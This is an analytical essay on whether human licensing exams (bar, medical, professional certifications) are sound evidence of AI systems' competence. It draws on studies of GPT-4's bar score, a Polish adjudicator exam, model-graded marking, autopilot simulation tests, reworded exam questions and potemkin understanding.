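A later study found a similar gap among doctors who took ABIM's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) reports that seven-day mortality was 8% lower for patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter than for those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. The study covered more than 4,000 doctors and 260,000 hospital stays and again compared doctors within hospitals. The hospital stays took place during the two years before the doctors took the assessment, so the scores were associated with past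 performance.

### Lawyers and the bar exam

Bar exams, which most American lawyers must pass to get a licence, have weaker evidence behind them. Some of it comes from four states that abolished diploma privilege in the 1980s. Diploma privilege had let graduates of one law school in each state practise without taking the exam. *Does the Bar Exam Protect the Public?* (Rozema, 2021) used the change to estimate how the exam requirement affects the share of lawyers publicly disciplined for misconduct. The study compared graduates of those schools licensed before and after the change, using lawyers from nearby states with unchanged rules as a control group.

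The requirement made little difference during the first ten years of practice. Within 25 years, it had reduced the share of lawyers with a public sanction from 5.1% to 3.9%, according to the paper's conclusion as reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Rozema* (2021).

The delay is odd, because if the exam worked by keeping out people who didn't know enough law, the benefit should have appeared early, when new lawyers had little experience to make up for the gaps. Rozema also warns that the same states changed other rules around the same time, for example by adding an ethics exam, so the estimate includes the effects of those changes. Discipline is also a poor measure of competence, because a lawyer can do mediocre work for decades without committing misconduct.

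A study in Nevada measured competence more directly by comparing new lawyers' bar exam scores with ratings of how effective they were in practice. Nevada Lawyer (2023) reports that scores on the multiple-choice part had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. Scores on the essays and practical writing tasks predicted the ratings no better overall, but they correlated modestly with judges' ratings.

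UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where one of the study's authors works, adds that nearly half of the lawyers who failed at their first attempt performed as well as or better than those who passed first time. If the exam had no predictive value, about half would be expected to match or beat a typical lawyer who passed first time, so "nearly half" is close to no relationship. However, the lawyers who failed at first must have passed eventually, because they were rated as practising lawyers. The study therefore doesn't cover candidates who never passed, whom the exam is supposed to keep out.

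Bar examiners can reasonably reply that their exam, like other licensing exams, sets only a minimum standard. The Bar Examiner, a magazine for the people who run the exams, argues that lawyers who lack the competence tested would put clients at risk, even though passing doesn't guarantee success in practice.

How well an exam predicts people's work therefore depends on the exam and the outcome chosen. An AI system that "passed a professional exam" may have passed one that predicts patients' deaths in hospital, or one whose multiple-choice half predicts almost nothing about the lawyers who have passed it.

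### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

The most famous exam result for a language model came from the bar exam. In 2023, researchers from Casetext, a legal technology company, and a Stanford centre gave the Uniform Bar Exam to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reported that the model passed every part and scored in the 90th percentile. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave its combined score as 297 out of 400, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. OpenAI reported 298.

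A percentile depends on who else took the exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, notes that the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. GPT-4's reported 90th percentile seems to come from an unofficial conversion based on the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score much lower than July takers. In Illinois, the median February score was equivalent to about 264, compared with 282 in July.

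Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and changed only the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark, and GPT-4 outscored 62% of them all. So of every 100 candidates, about 69 passed, and GPT-4 outscored 31 of those 69, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%. The estimates rely on assumptions, including normally distributed scores, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute.

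The marking of the written answers is also uncertain. Official markers train for the job, follow a detailed guide for each question and practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Lawyers on the research team marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with sample answers that Maryland had published as good, but nobody knows what marks those samples had received. Martínez did replicate the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

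A model's score also depends on how the tester prompts it. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which would put it at the 48th percentile of people who passed. When given detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%, which would put it at the 82nd.

For a licence, it only matters that GPT-4 passed, which it did whichever test takers it is compared with, if the essay marks are roughly right. The gap between its results on the two halves of the exam is more interesting. It did best on the multiple-choice questions, which had almost no connection with lawyers' ratings in Nevada, and worst on the written work, which had at least some connection with judges' opinions.

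Martínez gives two further reasons to doubt that the exam measures a person's or a model's ability to practise law. The exam tests general principles that aren't the law of any particular state, and practising law doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People who pass learn their own state's law on the job, but a model's developer would have to show separately that the model knows it.

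### Over a thousand exams with a handful of questions each

*Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* covers 1,149 professional tests and reports that GPT-3 passed 39% of them, with a pass mark of 70%. GPT-3.5 scored exactly 70% on an American securities exam and 100% on a test for the Offensive Security Certified Professional, a respected qualification for people who break into computer systems to find weaknesses.

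Most of these tests were very short. The 5,197 questions came from about 1,100 practice exams, fewer than five per exam on average. A perfect score on five questions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 45%. The scores of 25% and 50% on the software testers' exam look like one and two right answers out of four. These results fail at the generalisation step, because another five questions could easily have given a different result.

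Extrapolating from test scores to the job is an even bigger problem for some of the tests. All of them were multiple-choice, but candidates for the real offensive security qualification have to break into a set of computers. GPT-3.5 also passed tests for sommeliers, beer tasters and drivers, with questions written by the researchers. A sommelier has to taste the wine. A written test can be useful for people, because someone who can describe the difference between two grape varieties has usually drunk wine made from both, but when a language model passes, it shows only that the model has read about wine.

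The study's human comparison has the same problem as GPT-4's percentile. On 100 of the questions, the researchers' own colleagues averaged 73.7% and a group of paid online workers averaged 43.4%. Each online worker got two dollars for the whole set, which gave them little reason to think long about the later questions. Whether a model scores better than humans could therefore depend on which group it is compared with.

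Later models have done much better on longer and harder exams. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, write that leading models score far above the human average on medical licensing exams and on the Chartered Financial Analyst exams for investment professionals.

### An adjudicator's exam in Poland

Few studies have given language models a complete professional exam and had the official examiners mark the answers. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, did so with the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The office that supports the Chamber wanted to know how far language models could help the Chamber's adjudicators.

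Human candidates need a law degree, a pass in a professional legal exam such as the one for judges or attorneys, five years' legal experience and a clean criminal record. They then answer 50 single-choice questions, write a judgment on a fictional case in two hours, and attend an interview. The researchers left out the interview. They ran the models after the official exam, under the same time limits, and submitted the answers uncorrected. The models could search a database of statutes, commentary and past rulings, while the human candidates had to rely on memory.

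On the knowledge test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored 40% because query rate limits left time for only 30 of the 50 questions, of which it got 20 right. The examiners had expected more than 90% and thought a person with the same access to the statutes would have answered everything correctly.

GPT-4.1 had scored 88.4% on questions from earlier years with the same search system. The researchers had chosen that system because it did best on those past papers, and the examiners told them the new paper differed in difficulty. With only 50 questions, chance could easily move a score by 6 points, but the score dropped by 14 points. A developer's results on past papers may therefore overstate how well its system will do on the next one.

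The models did much worse on the written judgment. To pass, a candidate needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors. The examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, and said that all three would have been disqualified for fundamental errors anyway. Every model got zero for its use of legal provisions. Claude cited articles that don't exist, and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1's judgment looked professional at first, even to the examiners, but the model had invented a legal problem.

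The researchers also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, mark the same three judgments. They gave it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Examiners' mark | GPT-4o's mark | Examiners on legal provisions | GPT-4o on legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

With GPT-4o as the only marker, all three would have comfortably cleared the points threshold. GPT-4o ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, which the examiners had placed first, and its marks for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, compared with 29 for the examiners. Its marks were close to the examiners' only on style and language, at least for the two better judgments. This failure at the scoring step is particularly awkward because automated marking is popular as an alternative to slow and expensive expert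 marking. A supplier that reports a high mark on a written exam should have to say who or what did the marking.

The study is small, with one case and one judgment from each model. The examiners presumably knew they were marking software, which could have made them harsher. According to the paper, Claude was wrong to name one adjudicator because the case needed three, and GPT-4.1 was wrong to name several because the case needed one. Both criticisms can't be true of the same case. All three models are also more than a year old, so their marks are weak evidence of how today's best systems would do.

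Even so, Karp and colleagues describe a similar earlier result from Brazil, where language models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly when they had to draft a legal petition. An exam with only a multiple-choice stage would not reveal the weakness in drafting.

### Exam questions and real cases

Even a good written exam gives candidates facts they would have to find for themselves on the job. In the Polish exam, the case description clearly states the relevant facts and often leaves out irrelevant ones. In a real dispute, as Karp and colleagues note, the adjudicator has to find those facts in a collection of legal documents. Doctors similarly have to identify the important symptom when a patient mentions it last or not at all, and an exam question that begins with a tidy list of symptoms doesn't test whether they can.

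In a randomised study by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, language models did well at identifying medical conditions when the researchers gave them scenarios directly. Members of the public who worked through the scenarios with help from the same models did no better than a control group. The models' knowledge was apparently not enough when an ordinary person had to decide what to tell them and how to interpret the reply.

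Products for professionals can also fall short of what exam scores suggest. Karp and colleagues cite a study of AI legal research tools from major legal publishers, which found that 17% to 33% of answers contained false or unsupported statements, even though the tools searched legal databases before answering. A lawyer who has to check every citation may still save time, but that depends on how long the checking takes, which no exam measures.

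Models can also do better in use than an exam would suggest. Those that failed the Polish exam were very good at a narrower part of the job, checking formal points such as the filing date, the fee and whether the other parties received notice. An adjudicator checks these before considering the merits of an appeal. On 101 cases, drawn largely from the Chamber's own decisions and checked by hand, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on the yes-or-no points and 98.1% on the others.

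Those figures can mislead because real cases are lopsided. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that called every appeal punctual would be right 96% of the time. Karp and colleagues also reported the F1 score, which is less affected by this imbalance. It combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of relevant items that were flagged. GPT-4.1 averaged 97.3% on it. They conclude that a person should still review the results but expect a large gain in productivity.

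An authority that looked only at the exam would have rejected GPT-4.1 for everything, including work it does well. Testing each task separately would make more sense for software. People have to be licensed more broadly, because a separate exam for each thing a lawyer does would be impractical, and because a person who can write a sound judgment can normally also read a date.

### Tests designed for people

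The last point is an example of a broader objection. Ernest Davis argues in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD, that tests designed for humans take the basic features of human intelligence for granted. Test designers leave out whatever they can assume. A medical exam doesn't check whether the candidate knows that a patient can't be in two wards at once, because anyone who gets as far as the exam knows it.

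Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that grading questions by difficulty no longer works, because questions that are hard for people may be easy for a machine, and the reverse. Davis adds that machines may react to changes in wording that a person would hardly notice, and that exams rarely reward a candidate for saying "I don't know", although knowing when to stop and ask is essential in a hospital. Davis also warns that a system may make rare but grotesque errors that no human candidate would make, and that a few hundred questions are unlikely to reveal them.

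Some of his examples are out of date. He describes a program that could explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts but couldn't say whether one can fold a watermelon. Current language models handle that sort of question easily. His argument doesn't depend on this example, though, because every exam leaves many things untested. When a person takes the exam, we can rely on our experience of other people for those things, but for an AI system somebody has to check them.

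Melanie Mitchell (2023) points out in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* that a system can also get the right answer for a reason that has nothing to do with the work. One AI system that classified skin tumours had learned to look for a ruler in the photograph, because photographs of malignant tumours were more likely to include one. It did well on the test, even though a ruler has no bearing on whether a tumour is malignant. Human candidates use tricks as well, such as picking the longest answer, but a medical student who relied entirely on tricks would probably be found out in training. Mitchell also discusses contamination, where a model has seen the questions before (covered in a later section).

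These arguments all depend on a correlation between tested and untested abilities. Exams work for people because the two tend to go together. A candidate who knows the drug doses has usually also met patients, learned to ask for help and acquired some common sense. Researchers studied people to establish how well exams predict good work, so we can't assume their findings hold for AI systems.

Davis concludes only that a good result on a human test is unreliable evidence that AI systems have the untested abilities, not that they lack them. Sifakis's argument about drivers has the same limit.

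### What a pass and a failure are worth

Exams still provide some evidence. A model that correctly answers nearly all the questions on a medical licensing exam, and hasn't simply memorised them, has a great deal of medical knowledge in some form. A system without that knowledge could hardly do the job, so failing the exam is a good reason to reject it, as the bar examiners argue about human candidates.

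The same exam, with the same pass mark, can be good evidence that a person is fit to practise but useful mainly for rejecting candidates among AI systems. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of the candidates in each group are fit and that 95% of the fit ones pass. Among people, only 10% of the unfit candidates would pass, because those who lack the skills usually lack the knowledge too. A pass would then raise the probability that a person is fit from 50% to about 90%. Among AI systems, 80% of the unfit candidates would pass, because they have the knowledge without the other skills. A pass would then raise the probability only to 54%, while a failure would lower it to 20%.

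A failure can also be misleading if the system fails for a reason unrelated to the work. Claude scored 40% in Poland mostly because of a limit on how fast the researchers could query it. That score is a good reason to reject the set-up they used, since an adjudicator also has deadlines, but it is a poor measure of the model's knowledge of Polish law. The researchers could buy more capacity to speed up the system, which isn't possible for a slow human candidate.

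An authority could try to measure these probabilities instead of guessing them. Gray and colleagues' method would in principle work for AI systems too, if researchers had exam scores for many systems and outcomes for comparable patients treated with the help of each. Jabbour and colleagues recommend using outcomes such as readmissions to evaluate medical AI. They also suggest shadowing studies, in which staff can see a system's output but don't act on it, so a poor system wouldn't harm anyone.

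The exam scores might be of little use in such a study. If all the leading systems get nearly every question right, their scores can't show which of them work well in a hospital. It is similarly hard to learn much from the bar scores of lawyers, because they have all passed and their scores therefore span a narrower range.

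## Whether success carries over to equivalent and easier cases

Even an exam whose questions represent the work perfectly covers only a tiny part of it. The second premise in arguing from an exam pass is that success on this part carries over to the rest. For example, when a learner driver merges safely into heavy traffic, examiners assume the learner can also handle similar and easier merges.

### Two assumptions behind a short exam

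The premise combines two assumptions:

- Equivalence: a candidate who succeeds on one case will succeed on every equivalent case.
- Competence ordering: a candidate who succeeds on a harder case will succeed on every easier case of the same kind.

Write P(x) for success on case x, and x ≤ x′ when x is no harder than x′. The ordering then reads:

P(x′) and x ≤ x′ ⇒ P(x)

Equivalence is the special case of the ordering in which neither test case is harder than the other, so a system that violates equivalence also violates the ordering. As with equivalence, the tester has to judge difficulty from the cases themselves, before seeing any results.

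Together, the two assumptions greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task, each with five levels of difficulty, and each level has 1,000 variations that differ only in details such as names. That makes 100,000 cases. Equivalence lets the examiner test one variation per level, which leaves 100. If the candidate passes at the hardest level of each kind, the ordering makes it unnecessary to test the other four levels, which leaves 20. Without the assumptions, the examiner can draw conclusions only about the 20 cases tested.

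### Same score, different predictions

Suppose two candidates take an exam with one question at each of five levels, from easiest to hardest. The last row of the table gives the share of the actual work at each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidate B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of work | 40% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

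Both candidates score 3 out of 5. A's pattern, 11100, fits the ordering, so the examiner can summarise it as "competent up to level 3" and expect A to handle another level-2 case. B's pattern, 10110, does not fit, because B failed at level 2 but passed at levels 3 and 4, so no single level describes what B can do.

If the results hold for all cases at each level, A will succeed on 85% of the work and B on only 65%. An examiner who saved time by asking only the level-4 question would pass B and reject A.

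B may also have slipped on a question it would normally get right. With only one question per level, an examiner can't tell a slip from a real gap, and the difference matters because level 2 makes up 30% of the job.

### Four autopilots in simulated traffic

Driving is good for testing the ordering because the difficulty of a manoeuvre isn't a matter of opinion. A car that can merge safely with 100 metres of free road could also do so with 120. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this fact to test four open-source autopilots: Apollo (from the Chinese company Baidu), Autoware, and the autopilots of the driving simulators Carla and LGSVL.

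#### How the researchers built the cases

In each case, the test car has to merge, change lanes, or cross an intersection with a yield sign or traffic lights. In most cases, a second car is approaching on the road or lane that the test car is about to enter or cross, and a third car is ahead of the test car on the far side. The researchers make a case easier by moving either of the other cars further away.

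They first worked out how much room a correct autopilot would need. At full acceleration, Apollo driving at 36 km/h, 17.3 metres from a merge, reaches it in about 1.6 seconds. In that time a car travelling at the speed limit of 80 km/h covers about 35.6 metres, and it needs another 59.5 metres to brake to a stop. The arriving car must therefore start at least 95.1 metres from the merge. A similar calculation shows that the car ahead must be at least 21.8 metres beyond the merge, in case that car has stopped.

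These critical distances describe the hardest merge that is certain to be possible. If an autopilot that merged safely at these distances also did so whenever both gaps were larger, one test per speed would cover all of those cases. To check whether this holds, Li and colleagues varied both gaps from 0 to 320 metres, first in steps of 40 metres and then in finer steps wherever the autopilot switched from waiting to going.

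#### What the autopilots did

The 14,506 cases exposed 3,962 defects (27%), including collisions, traffic violations, software failures during lane changes, and stops that blocked the road.

| Autopilot | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 of 1,002 | 894 of 2,688 | 500 of 903 | 17 of 61 | 1,419 of 4,654 (30%) |
| Autoware | 176 of 979 | 0 of 381 | 329 of 849 | 10 of 60 | 515 of 2,269 (23%) |
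| Carla | 102 of 1,137 | 209 of 1,191 | 432 of 910 | 0 of 56 | 743 of 3,294 (23%) |
| LGSVL | 495 of 1,569 | 179 of 1,707 | 558 of 960 | 53 of 53 | 1,285 of 4,289 (30%) |

The percentages are a poor estimate of how often these autopilots would fail on a real road, because the researchers added test cases where they expected trouble. A result of zero defects can also be misleading. Autoware had none in lane changes because it never changed lanes, even with 320 metres free on both sides.

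#### Results that break the ordering

Most of the defects don't break the ordering as Li and colleagues define it. They call a result irrational if the autopilot goes ahead safely in one case and then has a problem when there is more room. The clearest example is Apollo merging from a standstill with another car 90 metres away:

| Gap to the car ahead | What Apollo did |
|---|---|
| 0 m | Waited |
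| 5 to 30 m | Merged safely |
| 35 to 85 m | Waited |
| 90 to 320 m | Hit the arriving car |

Apollo could merge behind a car 30 metres ahead but crashed when the road ahead was clear for 90 metres or more. In the crashes, it pulled out just as the other car reached the merge. These eight crashes were the only ones in Apollo's 1,002 merging cases, so all its merging accidents happened in cases that should have been easier than one it had handled.

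A short exam that tested only the hardest feasible merges and counted a safe wait as a pass would have missed these failures. The researchers tested merging at four speeds, which gives four such critical cases, and Apollo waited in all four without an accident.

The lane change tests gave similar results. At 36 km/h, with a car approaching from 60 metres behind, Apollo changed lanes safely when the gap ahead was between 60 and 70 metres, but the approaching car hit it when the gap was 75 metres or more. At 18 km/h, with a car 160 metres behind, Apollo succeeded when the gap ahead was 35 metres. Its software failed at every tested gap from 40 to 160 metres, and it succeeded again from 165 metres upwards.

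Whether a result counts as a violation can depend on how the examiner scores waiting. Starting from a standstill with at least 20 metres free ahead, Autoware waited safely when the arriving car was 200 metres away, crashed at 205 metres, and merged safely from 210 metres. Li and colleagues would not call this irrational, because Autoware never merged successfully with less room. But an examiner who scores only safety would record a pass, a failure and another pass as the case got easier. Testing in steps of 40 metres, at 200 and then 240, would have missed the crash.

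More distance doesn't always make a case easier. At 54 km/h, Apollo merged in front of a car that was about 65 to 80 metres away, but generally let it pass first when it was 90 to 150 metres away. This was partly because a car that started farther away had time to steer sideways within its lane and pass, while a closer car had to stop and let Apollo in. Nobody was in danger, and a human driver might well do the same.

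#### A failure of equivalence

The braking tests also reveal a problem with equivalence. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h, the last 20.4 of them after it has slowed to 54 km/h. But if it starts braking at 54 km/h, it needs 31.7 metres.

A car driven by Apollo at 54 km/h with an obstacle 25 metres ahead will stop in time if it has already been braking from a higher speed, but will hit the obstacle if it has just begun to brake. Apollo increases its braking gradually, so the outcome depends on how long the car has been braking as well as on its speed and distance from the obstacle. Two situations with the same speed and distance are therefore not necessarily equivalent. The same is true for Autoware and Carla, but not for LGSVL.

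A tester who knew about the brakes would treat these as two different situations, but with a black box, the tester may not know which hidden differences matter.

#### How far the results reach

These are open autopilots, not current commercial robotaxis. The versions were available in 2024 or earlier, and LGSVL's dated from 2021. Li and colleagues acknowledged the objection that companies build industrial autopilots much more carefully, but they still thought autonomous driving was a long way from acceptable safety guarantees.

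The simulator also gave the autopilots the other cars' positions, so the failures came from how the autopilots chose manoeuvres, not from misread camera images. Li and colleagues say that such anomalies may be inherent in neural networks but may equally be "the result of sloppy design". The experiments are therefore weak evidence that neural networks in particular fail easier cases after passing harder ones. But they do show that an examiner can't assume a driving system that passes one case will pass an easier one, even when the physics makes it plain which is easier.

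The systems could behave less consistently in real use than in the tests, because the researchers removed sources of randomness to make their results reproducible. They changed Autoware's scheduling, disabled an option in Apollo that could vary the timing of its modules, and held random settings constant in the other two.

### Reworded exam questions

A legal question has no quantity, such as distance, that testers can increase to make it easier. For a written exam, testers usually change a question in a way that should not change the correct answer, which is a form of metamorphic testing.

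*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* did this with the exams for software testers. The researchers first gave 60 models 30 sample exams with 1,171 questions in total. Only two models passed all 30: the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

For each of these two models, the researchers then picked 87 questions that the model had answered correctly. They changed the questions in six ways, and a certified professional checked that the meaning stayed the same. One change replaced words with synonyms, such as "Which of the given claims" for "Which of the following statements". Others added one or more neutral sentences, reordered the options, or added irrelevant options. The last replaced every option with an irrelevant one and added "none of above" as the right answer.

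GPT-5 answered 482 of the 515 changed questions correctly (93.6%), and Gemini answered 471 (91.5%). Both had scored 100% on the original versions, because the researchers had selected questions that the models got right.

Memorising the answer letters can't explain scores this high, though memorising the content of the answers as well could. The 6 to 9% failure rate is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 doesn't always give the same answer to the same question and might have missed a few of the original questions on a second attempt. A fair comparison would have asked the unchanged questions again and subtracted those errors.

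"None of above" caused 12 of GPT-5's 33 errors. GPT-5 failed about one in seven questions with this change, compared with about one in 20 with the other five changes. This change is also the least convincing as an equivalent case, because it removes the correct answer. A candidate who chooses the most plausible option will do well on an ordinary multiple-choice exam but badly on this version. People also take exams this way, but in a hospital nobody guarantees that one of the four diagnoses being considered is right.

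Gemini made 5 to 8 errors with each kind of change, including 8 when the researchers only substituted synonyms. That is more worrying, because a client or patient will rarely use the exact words of an exam.

#### Difficulty levels

The exams also label their questions by level, which allows a rough check of the ordering. Gemini correctly answered 98% of the questions on recalling a term, 89% on understanding, 86% on applying a concept and 81% on analysis.

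On average, the model did worse on harder questions. But a decline in average scores doesn't show that success on a particular harder question guarantees success on an easier one. Gemini could have answered analysis questions about security testing correctly while missing simpler ones on the same subject, and the totals wouldn't reveal it. The levels also aren't strictly ordered. Analysing a testing plan doesn't logically require knowing what a particular term means, whereas merging into a small gap requires everything needed to merge into a large one.

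When a model fails an easy question, the question itself may be bad. All 60 models missed the same 15 questions, most of which asked for the best answer rather than the only correct one. One asked for a typical input device that is guaranteed to comply with gaming devices. The options were a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen (the official answer) and a joystick.

### Taking the same exam three times

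The simplest equivalent case is the same question asked again. The researchers ran models such as GPT-5 three times because the randomness in these models' answers couldn't be switched off. The paper reports only the averages, but one of them shows an inconsistency.

The standard version of GPT-5 averaged 64.2% over three runs of the exam for testers in the gambling industry, which is 77 of 120 points. Each run was worth 40 points, and a pass required 26. Since the researchers gave half marks for some answers, three failures could add up to at most 76.5 points, while three passes would add up to at least 78. GPT-5 must therefore have passed at least once and failed at least once on the same questions.

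One or two answers can decide the result for a candidate so close to the pass mark, so different results don't necessarily mean that the model was wildly erratic. A person might also get a different result on another day. A hospital or law firm would still want to know how many individual answers changed between runs, because it has to act on individual answers.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 67.5% on the same exam, so it counts as having passed all 30 exams, while the standard version passed 29. The paper describes the two as the same underlying model with minor changes. On another exam, about testing with generative AI, they scored 94.9% and 71.7%. That gap is much too large to come from one or two answers, and the paper does not explain it.

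### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Examiners also rely on a student who can use an idea in one way being able to use it in others. If a student clearly explains what a haiku is, the teacher expects them to recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may not for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats a concept as a rule that sorts examples into valid and invalid ones. There is one correct rule, f*, and a set of rules, F_h, that people might have in mind. The set is small because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

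A good exam can show that a person understands a concept by asking only a few questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of questions a "keystone" if a person could answer all of them correctly only by following the correct rule for the concept. But a language model might follow strange rules that no person would, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still fail elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

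In one test, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

To measure how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then measured how often it failed to use them:

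| Task | Reported failure rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The models answered a little over a quarter of the questions in the first row wrongly. The table shows twice that rate because guessing would give the right answer half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean "no better than chance". The other two rows give error rates without this doubling, and 40% is high for concepts that the model had just defined correctly.

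The study treats a correct definition as a keystone, on the grounds that we trust people who can define a concept to have understood it, but many teachers would disagree. Students memorise the definition of the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with a project because of what one has already spent on it) and then fail to spot it in an example, which is why exams usually ask for both. The study shows that definitions are poor keystones for these models, but not how much better they are for people.

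A model's clear explanation of a drug interaction is weak evidence that it will notice the interaction in a patient's list of medicines. An examiner should test directly whether it does.

#### Have newer models improved?

None of the seven models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, is among the leading systems of 2026. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was better than DeepSeek-V3 at classifying examples but worse at editing them.

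GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash are much newer, and they still answered more than nine in ten of the reworded exam questions correctly. The failure rates in the two studies, around 40% and less than 10%, are not directly comparable, because replacing a few words is a much milder change than moving from a definition to an application, and the researchers retested only the two best models on the reworded questions. To find out whether the gap has narrowed, researchers would have to give old and new models the same test.

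A newer model version doesn't guarantee a higher exam score, let alone that success will carry over better to equivalent and easier cases. In the software testing study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 28 and 27 of the 30 exams, fewer than the earlier GPT-5.

### People break the ordering too

No human candidate satisfies the two assumptions perfectly. People misread questions, get tired, and forget simple things. Wording also affects their answers. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, 72% of participants chose a disease programme that would certainly save 200 of 600 people over a gamble. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

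Exam theory allows for this by making the ordering a matter of probability. In a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, a candidate with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A candidate is always less likely to answer a harder question correctly, but any pattern of answers is possible. If the five levels in the earlier example are one unit of difficulty apart, the pattern 11100 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as 10110, whatever the candidate's ability. Among a few thousand human candidates, an examiner would see 10110 fairly often and would not find it unusual.

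If the Rasch model holds, examiners can simply add up the marks, because the total score contains all the information the answers give about ability. A and B therefore get the same estimate. The examiner should treat B's failure at level 2 as a slip and expect B to succeed there about 83% of the time.

That advice is sound only for candidates who fit the model. If B is a machine with a real gap at level 2, the examiner will be badly wrong about 30% of the work. A few more level-2 questions would reveal the gap, because under the model B has only about a 1 in 200 chance of failing three more in a row.

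People and machines therefore differ more in what an examiner can assume about exceptions to the ordering than in whether such exceptions occur. Long experience with human candidates suggests that most of their exceptions are slips. Nobody has that experience with a new AI system, and Apollo's crashes occurred in a solid block of neighbouring cases.

### What a longer or adaptive exam could repair

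Asking more questions at every level would help to distinguish occasional mistakes from gaps in ability. This is easy with a language model, which doesn't get tired, as long as someone can mark the answers. Repeating the same questions is even easier and would show how much of the score depends on luck.

An adaptive exam would make things worse if it followed the usual design for humans. In such an exam, like the one American nurses take for their licence, a computer chooses a harder question after a success and an easier one after a failure. This saves time by assuming that a candidate who passes at one level would also pass at the levels below it. If both candidates from the earlier example start at level 3, A passes, fails at level 4, and finishes with level 3. B passes at levels 3 and 4, fails at level 5, and finishes with level 4. B never gets a level-2 question, so the exam places the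 worse candidate higher.

Testers can also adapt their tests to find failures. Li and colleagues used finer steps wherever an autopilot changed its behaviour, and found Autoware's crash at 205 metres that way. The method works well if the tester knows which quantities to vary and can measure them. Speeds and distances are obvious choices for driving, but for a question about a patient, the tester would have to guess whether the model is sensitive to the order of the symptoms, the patient's name or something that no examiner has thought of.

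Marking all versions of a question as a group would reveal inconsistency. If GPT-5 got credit for one of its 87 selected questions only when it answered every changed version correctly, its score would fall from 93.6% to between 62% and 86%. Its 33 errors affected at least 12 questions, because each question had only one "none of above" version, and at most 33. This rule is severe, and few people have ever taken an exam under it, but it matches the claim that a licensing authority wants to make about equivalent cases.

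Developers could also design systems so that success on hard cases implies success on easier ones. Li and colleagues recommend conventional software for a car's decisions, with AI limited to perception, partly because engineers can then reason from the worst case to all the milder ones. They also want autopilots to behave the same way every time. A manufacturer that could demonstrate both properties would deserve a shorter exam, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose language model that has them.

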